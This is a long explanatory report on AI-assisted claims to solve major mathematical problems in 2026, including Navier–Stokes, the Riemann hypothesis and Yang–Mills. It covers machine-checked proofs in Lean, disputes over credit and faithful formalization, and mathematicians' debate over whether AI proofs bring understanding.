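Problems that most mathematicians know by name began to fall in July 2026, when a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures roughly how much a map stretches space near each point. For this example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (x − y², y), reverses the original. Keller asked whether every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant can be reversed by another polynomial map. A single map that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same place refutes the conjecture, and anyone can check it with routine algebra.

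At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. In September, Kakaes reported in *Transformation* that a language model had found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, meaning a consistent way to cover the sphere with complex-number coordinates.

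The table lists the best-known results from August to November. Two of them are partial results on the Riemann hypothesis.

| Problem and date of announcement | Posed | Age in years | AI system | Human role | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros on the critical line (10 August) | Part of Riemann, 1859 | 167 | A research version of Claude | Posed the problem, guided the work, examined the result | Bound raised from 41.6% to 67.2%; checked in Lean |
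| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (8 September) | 1934 | 92 | Internal OpenAI model, about 10,000 AI agents | Developed the underlying method; steered the agents | Checked in Lean; a stronger result claimed in November |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis (6 October) | Part of Riemann, 1859 | 167 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Edited the paper | Claimed by OpenAI |
| Unique Games Conjecture (6 October) | 2002 | 24 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Posed the problem to the model | Claimed by OpenAI |
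| Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | 1999 | 27 | OpenAI model | Experts are organizing the review | Disproof public; checked in Lean, according to OpenAI |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions (26 October) | 1917, in its first form | 109 | OpenAI model | Experts are studying the output | Proof public |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (26 October) | 2000, as a prize problem | 26 | OpenAI model | Five physicists are examining the proof | Proof withheld |
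| Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | 1859 | 167 | Claude | Levent Alpöge guided it towards an initial idea | Passed independent Lean checks; mathematicians still studying it |

### The work that led to Navier–Stokes

In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier–Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalized sense, but nobody could show that the solutions always stay smooth. A solution that doesn't stay smooth develops a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer, and the same for each of six other Millennium Prize Problems.

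Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the solution to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo studied the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, or internal friction. They simulated a cylinder of fluid whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and found a singularity. However, the fluid in the prize problem has no walls, and a cylinder's walls can help cause a singularity.

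In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different route, without relying on computer simulation. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, build a solution from infinitely many layers. In each layer the fluid moves smoothly under a smooth outside force, and the layers together produce a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the total force from all the layers was not smooth. The remaining step was to find layers whose total force stays smooth, as the prize problem requires.

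Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach about a year before the announcement, with help from language models. Progress was slow, but according to Scientific American, they proved on 15 August 2026 that the Euler equations can break down. A week later they had a proof that Lean accepted.

### OpenAI's 88 hours

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they tried the model on all the open ones. The rumour was wrong, but it came from real progress by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

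The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and solving any one is enough for the prize. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space and in space that repeats, respectively. Versions C and D state that motion can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of AI agents. It also gave them easier problems, including one about the Euler equations with no outside force, which about 100 agents solved in 50 hours.

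That success led OpenAI's researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Partway through, they replaced the model with a further-trained version. The agents proved C and D on 5 September, after 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, at a cost of millions of dollars. GPT-6 Astra then formalized the proof in 17 hours.

The solution is a vortex that starts from a fluid at rest, spirals inward, and becomes thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite. Inside it, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations become enormous but nearly cancel, so the outside force can stay smooth. Since the proof uses an outside force, it did not settle versions A and B. Understanding AI reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

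The 10,000 AI agents relied on human judgement as well as the problem's statement. People chose which problems to try, saw that the Euler result mattered, and decided when to stop working on everything else. The rumour also gave them a reason to think a large investment might pay off.

### Who deserves the credit?

OpenAI accepts that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, but claims credit for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products in his research, and Quanta Magazine reports that he appeared to suggest in a statement that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication. The company says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. It also says that its proofs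 differ significantly from theirs and that the two Euler results are different theorems.

Nobody has shown publicly that the model benefited from the pair's drafts. Even if it did not, both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called those two the heroes of the story.

In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer of EPFL recalls general agreement that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. AI therefore brought forward an answer that people already thought was close. It may have saved a year or 20 years, but probably not another 90 years.

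### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, which is very different from the Navier–Stokes run. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would treat any claim about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

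Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, collects mathematicians' reactions. Steven Strogatz singled out a result on multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers). The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps. The best previous method took about *n* to the power 2.37, and OpenAI claims to have lowered the exponent to 2.25. Nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster, because such methods are usually faster only when *n* is astronomically large.

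The release also includes a claimed proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. Khot conjectured that, for a certain type of puzzle with many constraints, it is hard to distinguish cases where almost all the constraints can hold at once from cases where almost none can. Many results about the limits of approximation algorithms assume the conjecture is true. This problem was not neglected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Zvi quotes, writes that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

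Another manuscript claims to resolve the free group factor problem, which dates to the 1940s according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* in International Business Times. Roberts points out in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that none of the manuscripts solves a Millennium problem.

### Comparing 372 out of 4,000 with the old pace

OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved at least 372, but that is the number of families of related results. OpenAI describes the release as containing solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of problems, and it claims only about 234 full solutions.

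If all 372 count, the success rate is 9.3 per cent. At the baseline hazard rate of 0.59 per cent a year, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 problems in a year. Hindustan Times identifies the model as the one that solved Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI began training that model on 28 August. The campaign therefore lasted at most 39 days before the release, and mathematicians would solve only two or three of the problems in that time at the baseline rate.

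The comparison exaggerates the acceleration because the two sets of problems differ. Bergal's conjectures were famous enough to appear on Wikipedia. OpenAI has not released data on the problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how hard the 4,000 were. If they resembled the Erdős list, a fairer baseline would be the rate at which Erdős problems were marked "solved" before AI, which was 12 per cent a year. At that rate, about 51 of the 4,000 would be solved in 39 days.

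The number of successes also depends on the standard of proof. Hindustan Times counts 127 solved problems that came with Lean proofs, fewer than the 156 or so that Leech and colleagues' figure of 42 per cent implies. Different choices of baseline and standard lead to very different estimates:

| What counts as a success | Number | Compared with 2.5 expected (famous conjectures) | Compared with 51 expected (Erdős problems) |
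|---|---|---|---|
| Has a Lean proof | 127 | 51 times | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI claims a full solution | 234 | 94 times | 4.6 times |
| Any family of results | 372 | 149 times | 7.3 times |

Even the lowest estimate is a substantial acceleration, but it is far below the highest. Some of the problems were well known. Zvi cites a ranking, Proof of Atlas, under which the release includes 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, though some of the 90 are probably partial results. At the famous-conjecture rate, mathematicians would solve about three of those 500 in a year.

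The 9.3 per cent also shouldn't be treated as a new hazard rate because it comes from OpenAI's model trying a large stock of problems for the first time, whereas the historical rate describes solutions that arrived year after year. The model presumably solved the problems within its reach, so it would probably solve a much smaller share of the remaining 3,600 or so if it tried them again with the same budget.

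### Three claims on 26 October

OpenAI's next announcement began with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula has *n* variables, each true or false, and every clause contains three of them. Trying every combination of values takes 2^*n* steps. Faster methods exist, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the number of steps for any method must grow at least as fast as 2^(δ*n*) for some fixed δ above zero.

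The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI as saying that its system disproved the hypothesis and that Lean verified the result. A disproof does not settle P versus NP. For example, a method that took 2^√*n* steps would refute the hypothesis but be far too slow to show that P equals NP. Impagliazzo and Paturi are now leading the group that will examine the disproof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*.

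A set can contain a line segment of length one in every direction and still have zero volume. The Kakeya conjecture states that such a set must still have the full dimension of the space it sits in. Mathematicians had already proved this in up to three dimensions. OpenAI claims to have proved it in every dimension by proving a stronger result called local smoothing, which also implies Stein's restriction conjecture. Counting each of these famous problems as a separate solution would therefore count one breakthrough several times.

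Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between fundamental particles. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as consistent mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claims to have proved only that the theory exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so for now the claim is much weaker evidence than a published proof.

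### Three steps to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, its zeros (the points where it equals zero) have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2. The line of points with that real part is called the critical line.

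The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. To measure this, let Λ(n) be log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ(n) for all *n* up to *x* is close to *x*. If no zero has a real part above θ, the sum differs from *x* by at most about *x*^θ, ignoring smaller factors. Under the Riemann hypothesis, θ is 1/2, so for *x* = 10^16 the difference is at most about 10^8.

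In August Anthropic announced that at least 67.2 per cent of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are on the critical line, a result that came out of an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The previous bound was 41.6 per cent. The paper names Claude (2026) as its author, but Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Raising the percentage further, even to 100, would not by itself prove the hypothesis, because there could still be exceptions if they became rare enough among larger and larger zeros.

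In October, OpenAI claimed that no zero anywhere has a real part above 7/8, which limits how far any exception could be from the line. Earlier theorems excluded zeros only from a region that narrows higher up the complex plane. For *x* = 10^16, the new bound limits the error in the sum over primes to about 10^14, still a million times the limit under the full hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had done this would instantly receive a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the result required more than OpenAI's usual procedure, which takes about three hours of computing, and people edited the paper for readability.

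On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note sketching the argument. He also claims the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the same prediction to a larger family of functions. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code, and every checker accepted it.

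Little is known about the ideas in the proof. Mehr News' *کلاود مسئله ۱۶۷ ساله ریاضی را حل کرد*, an Iranian report, mentions von Mangoldt sums, which are weighted sums over primes built from Λ(n), and theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Number theorists have used both for decades, so any new idea must be in how the proof combines them or in steps the short descriptions leave out.

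The work took about six weeks of intense effort, according to Ekonomist's *Matematik dünyası bu iddiayı konuşuyor*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Alpöge told reporters that he helped steer Claude towards an initial idea and that Claude then went well beyond him. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* adds that it was unclear how much each contributed and how much computing they used. We therefore cannot compare the computing used with that used for Navier–Stokes.

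### A rival proof by a person

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished writing it. According to HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann*, the draft also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and nobody has checked it by computer. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

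What we can infer about timescales from the Riemann result depends heavily on whether this draft is correct. If it is, a person solved the problem at about the same time, and AI brought the first complete proof forward by months. If it contains a fatal error, AI may have saved decades. At a hazard rate of 0.59 per cent, the chance of a human proof in any given year is only about 1 in 170, which is a reason to wait for the checks before relying on the draft.

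### A list from before AI

The Millennium problems are a useful test because the Clay Institute chose them in 2000, before anyone could select problems to suit AI. Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003. From the list's publication to the end of 2025, the seven problems were open for a combined total of about 157 years. If each problem had a 0.59 per cent chance of being solved each year, we would expect 0.93 solutions in that time, and there was one.

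Six problems were open at the start of 2026. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were solved within eleven weeks of each other. At the historical rate, mathematicians would solve one of the six about every 28 years, and the chance of solving two or more in one year would be about 1 in 1,900. Even if each problem had a 1 per cent chance of being solved each year, that chance would be only about 1 in 700.

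These odds overstate how surprising the year was, because mathematicians already expected Navier–Stokes to be resolved soon and the two efforts shared people and ideas. Even so, the historical rate matched the list for 25 years and is a very bad fit for 2026.

### What did not fall

Four Millennium problems remain: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and Yang–Mills. OpenAI set AI agents to work on all four in September, but the test was short because it soon moved the agents to Navier–Stokes. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the October release contained advances related to three of the five problems then open, including Riemann. For example, OpenAI proved the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of objects, but not in general.

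The Yang–Mills mass gap is still open even if OpenAI's existence proof is right. The physicist Edward Witten, a member of the group that advises OpenAI on its mathematical releases, thinks a proof of the gap is far off.

More than 3,600 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems have no published result. OpenAI published the results it judged significant, so the model may have solved some of the others in ways that seemed too minor to release. A list of the problems it failed to solve would be at least as useful as the list of successes, because it could show whether the model failed mainly on the problems mathematicians had worked on longest, on problems in particular subjects, or on problems that seem to need a new theory.

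Elliptic curves are a better-documented case. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and mathematicians want to know which fractions *x* and *y* solve them. Some curves have infinitely many solutions, all of which can be found from a few starting points. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points that each produce infinitely many solutions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a largest possible rank.

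Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, a systems engineer, announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and searchers have since found three of rank at least 32. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, found two of the three. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10^19 curves.

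Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new record curves come from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. He found a surface that produces high-rank curves when sliced in the right way, and Li has since found several other useful surfaces. But a higher record cannot show that ranks are unlimited. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find the third rank-32 curve, thinks any progress on that question needs a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

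### Forecasts and outcomes

In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. Alpöge announced his proof about three months later. The article may have been right that the August theorem was not a step towards a proof, but that was a poor guide to how long the proof would take.

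Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. It also reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. For the five problems still open after Navier–Stokes, the historical rate gives only about 3 per cent for a full year. The superforecasters' estimate was therefore well above the historical rate, but still too low. This is weak evidence of bad forecasting, though, since events given a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten.

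Some expectations were too high. When the rank-30 and rank-31 curves appeared, Combes half expected a new record every week from some unpublished method, but the record stopped at 32. Failed predictions of slow progress get more attention than failed predictions of fast progress, because a solution is more newsworthy than a problem that stays open.

### New concepts or known ones?

In March, Tao explained that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect solving them to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Most of the results whose methods are known are better described as new connections than as new types of mathematics. For example, the August theorem on zeta zeros combines standard tools of number theory with Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem of algebra. Anthropic itself presents the theorem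 as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

For Navier–Stokes, people supplied the main idea, and AI found a way to keep the force smooth. That step may contain a new method that others can use, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard has found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. It is even less clear what is new in the Riemann proof. A proof that nobody has yet managed to explain could still contain a new concept, so there is reason to withhold judgement.

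We can't conclude that AI can only combine existing ideas. Mathematicians also make many of their best discoveries by connecting known subjects, and a connection that nobody noticed for 80 years is a real contribution. But people had stated nearly all of these problems precisely before any AI system tried them. Yang–Mills comes closest to an exception. Its prize description requires a theory to satisfy axioms "at least as strong" as certain published ones, which leaves some room for judgement about what it means for the theory to exist.

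## Is a question settled when a machine has checked the proof?

When mathematicians publish a proof in the usual way, readers expect to get four things together:

- a valid derivation, in which every step follows from earlier ones
- a precise statement that says what people meant by the question
- a written proof that makes the same argument as the one somebody checked
- an explanation from which other people can learn why the result is true and how to use the method elsewhere

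A successful check in Lean guarantees only that the derivation is valid. In the autumn of 2026, several famous results appeared with some of these things missing, and mathematicians disagreed about which ones were necessary.

### Checking 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge did not publish his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an ordinary paper. His reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, was that a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. Confidence in the proof therefore depends on software.

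On 21 November the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes them as two groups, but they endorsed a joint statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and also found no errors.

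Proof-checking software can have bugs, and malicious code in a Lean file could interfere with the checker. Mint describes how the verifiers guarded against both. They used several checkers written in different programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The verifiers also ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof, so nothing in the original files could affect the result.

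Sutherland's checks were surprisingly quick. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Another hit a computation limit on five of the 175,187 files, then passed them when he raised the limit. He also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom.

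The verifiers could easily confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement for Mathlib in March 2025, 20 months before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem about primes in Lean, which would probably have exposed a serious mistake in the basic definitions. Sutherland also tested the statement against other forms known to be equivalent.

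The result is slightly narrower than the phrase "generalized Riemann hypothesis" may suggest. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of the zeta function, but not every function to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis. The Clay Institute still listed the original problem as unsolved on 22 November. It considers awarding the prize only after an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

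A hidden logical error now seems very unlikely, probably less likely than in many published theorems. Ordinary review can miss errors for a long time. Quanta Magazine reports that an influential 1996 paper claimed the six-dimensional sphere has no complex structure. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong, because in August 2026 Alpöge announced such a structure, which he found with Claude.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

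For Yang–Mills theory, choosing the right statement was much harder. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post by Peter Woit of Columbia University, names the five physicists who examined OpenAI's proof: David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint reports that they compared the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, with the problem it was meant to solve. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

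If Lean has checked every step of a proof, a reader can responsibly approve it after studying only the final statement and the definitions it uses, since these determine what has been proved. But the reader must also be sure that those definitions capture the question.

Woit thinks they do not. To construct Yang–Mills theory, physicists start with approximations on a finite grid of points, then make the grid finer and the region larger. One way to show that a limit exists is a compactness argument, which proves that some selection from the approximations settles on a limit. Different selections can settle on different limits, so the argument may not determine which limit is the right one. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … contains one selection that settles on 0 and another that settles on 1.

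Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the prize problem excludes existence proofs of this kind unless the solver also proves properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and certain axioms. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind they excluded. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* adds that the paper accompanying the proof states that it does not establish the mass gap or the uniqueness of the limit.

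Jaffe's approval counts against Woit, since Jaffe helped write the rule that Woit cites. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", which doesn't necessarily mean that it solves half the prize problem. The disagreement depends on which properties of the limit the Lean theorem includes, and whether they are enough. A reader pointed out in a comment on Woit's first post that there may be no standard list of properties that would convince everyone that someone had constructed Yang–Mills theory and not some other theory. Physicists would have to agree on such a list before Lean could help.

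OpenAI also claimed to have constructed a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. The committee has since released the 1,147 pages and further assessments. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that the constructed theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. If he is right, even a flawless proof would be about a different theory.

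### When Lean checks a different proof

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and two colleagues examined whether OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes makes the same argument as its Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small experiment. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem,

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

with a wrong proof that factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the left side is 1 and this product is −1, so the factorization cannot be right. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily conclude that the original proof was sound.

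This happens because the AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

For Navier–Stokes, Hansen's team asked Astra to compare particular passages of the paper with the corresponding code. It took about three minutes on each. They then checked the discrepancies by hand, which was much slower, and set out two of them in detail:

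- One step estimates how large the solution of an equation can be. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the written proof requires *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version requires *m* + 5. The written estimate is therefore stronger than the one Lean checked.
- Another step limits the effect of pressure far from the centre of the fluid. Here the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. The written proof cites a published theorem that the code avoids, and the two bounds are hard to compare.

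The team does not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem would still be proved, but Lean would have checked the proof in the code rather than the one in the paper, which mathematicians are trying to learn from.

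The two examples are modest evidence of trouble. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so needing one more may do no harm. But a mathematician who used the stronger estimate in another problem would be relying on a result Lean had not verified. Papers with no formal version carry more risk. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated a construction that the other two used.

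Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation in general is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No computer can solve the halting problem in every case, so no automatic translator can be perfect for all mathematical writing. People can still compare one paper with one set of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### Can people learn anything from it?

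Readers may learn very little from a written proof, even one that matches its Lean version. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians agreed the Navier–Stokes result was correct, but that "the paper doesn't teach us much". It did not explain which parts were important and which were routine, or how the main idea might apply elsewhere. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard, who had also struggled to learn from the proof, said that answering the question had never been the only purpose.

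Haste was part of the trouble. Tristan Buckmaster called OpenAI's paper "terribly written", but he was also unhappy with his own preliminary results, which relied heavily on AI and which he had rushed out in response. Better writing might therefore solve some of the problem without any new mathematics.

A machine check may not be enough for the Riemann proof. Alpöge has acknowledged that he does not yet understand all of its arguments, some of which use methods outside his specialty. His work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read that many, although a good explanation would presumably leave out most of them.

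### What is a proof for?

On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems is a tool for reaching understanding and a rough measure of it. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies use the same problems to measure their models, so the companies can reach the answer without the insight. The signatories fear that producing answers faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

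Tao went further in a lecture at the California Institute of Technology on 9 October. According to The Indian Express, he said that optimizing for problem-solving alone had become "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore but are not the destination. In his view, failed attempts and partial progress can be more valuable than the solution, and a solution that arrives too early may stop people from trying other approaches.

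There is some evidence that people do stop. Noga Alon gave up working on Erdős problems once AI had started to solve them, and Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science says that OpenAI's model has solved entire research programmes, leaving young researchers little time to adapt. But nobody has measured how many useful ideas mathematics has lost as a result, or how many it has gained from AI proofs. The claim of overall harm is a prediction, and the signatories accept that AI could speed up real understanding.

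The signatories' main point is that much of the value of a mathematical problem comes from working on it. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, remarks that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* compares their fears to earlier worries about ballpoint pens and calculators. That comparison misses their point, because people who use a calculator want the answer to a sum.

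Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics is understanding, but expects the objections to become less convincing over time. In his reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols and then to computer-assisted proofs. They also accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not studied, so he sees machine-checked results as more tools of the same kind.

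Nguyen is right about people who only need to know that a theorem is true. Number theorists have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can drop the assumption without reading Alpöge's code. Nguyen's example of the classification of finite simple groups is less convincing. Perhaps no one person understands that whole proof, but people wrote its parts and could explain them to others. Some AI proofs may contain long stretches that nobody has ever understood.

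M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich whose response appears beside Nguyen's, agrees with the signatories about the purpose of mathematics but thinks they blame the wrong people. Universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers, so Doğan finds it strange to complain that machines have become good at it. This criticism of the profession is fair, but it does not show that faster production is harmless.

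Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, accepts that mathematics is in a crisis but did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of attitudes. Some mathematicians solve problems as a way to understand things, while others mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to succeed. He thinks that mathematics has benefited from people all along the spectrum, and that the declaration implies the problem-solvers have the wrong temperament. He says OpenAI has never paid him, though it has given him free access to models. According to *A curated, occasional list of essays, articles, lectures, and podcasts*, he and Martin Hairer, who signed the declaration, both serve on a group that advises the company on releasing results.

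Gowers tells a story that supports the signatories on one point. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He didn't know that Leonhard Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier. He failed but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. So people can learn from working on a problem that someone has already solved, as long as they still want to try.

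### How long does understanding take?

The wait for a certified proof has shortened even more clearly than the wait for a proof. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify all of it. Checking it with proof assistants then took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

There are far fewer data on how long people take to understand an AI proof:

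| Result | Time to a Lean proof | What people had done with the written or formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| Six-dimensional sphere | About three weeks at most | One expert had written a clearer account within about three weeks |
| Navier–Stokes | 17 hours | Mathematicians were still trying to follow it after nearly two months |
| Yang–Mills | 37 days | Five physicists had checked the statement without fully understanding the proof |
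| Riemann hypothesis | Five days at most | Rubinstein had drafted an explanation within two days of the announcement |

Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages on the six-dimensional sphere, which he had written with Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University told Quanta Magazine that it was very badly written. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago worked through the computations and produced a shorter, clearer version. Engel expects mathematicians to generalize the construction, but in mid-September Abouzaid thought they had only just begun to digest it.

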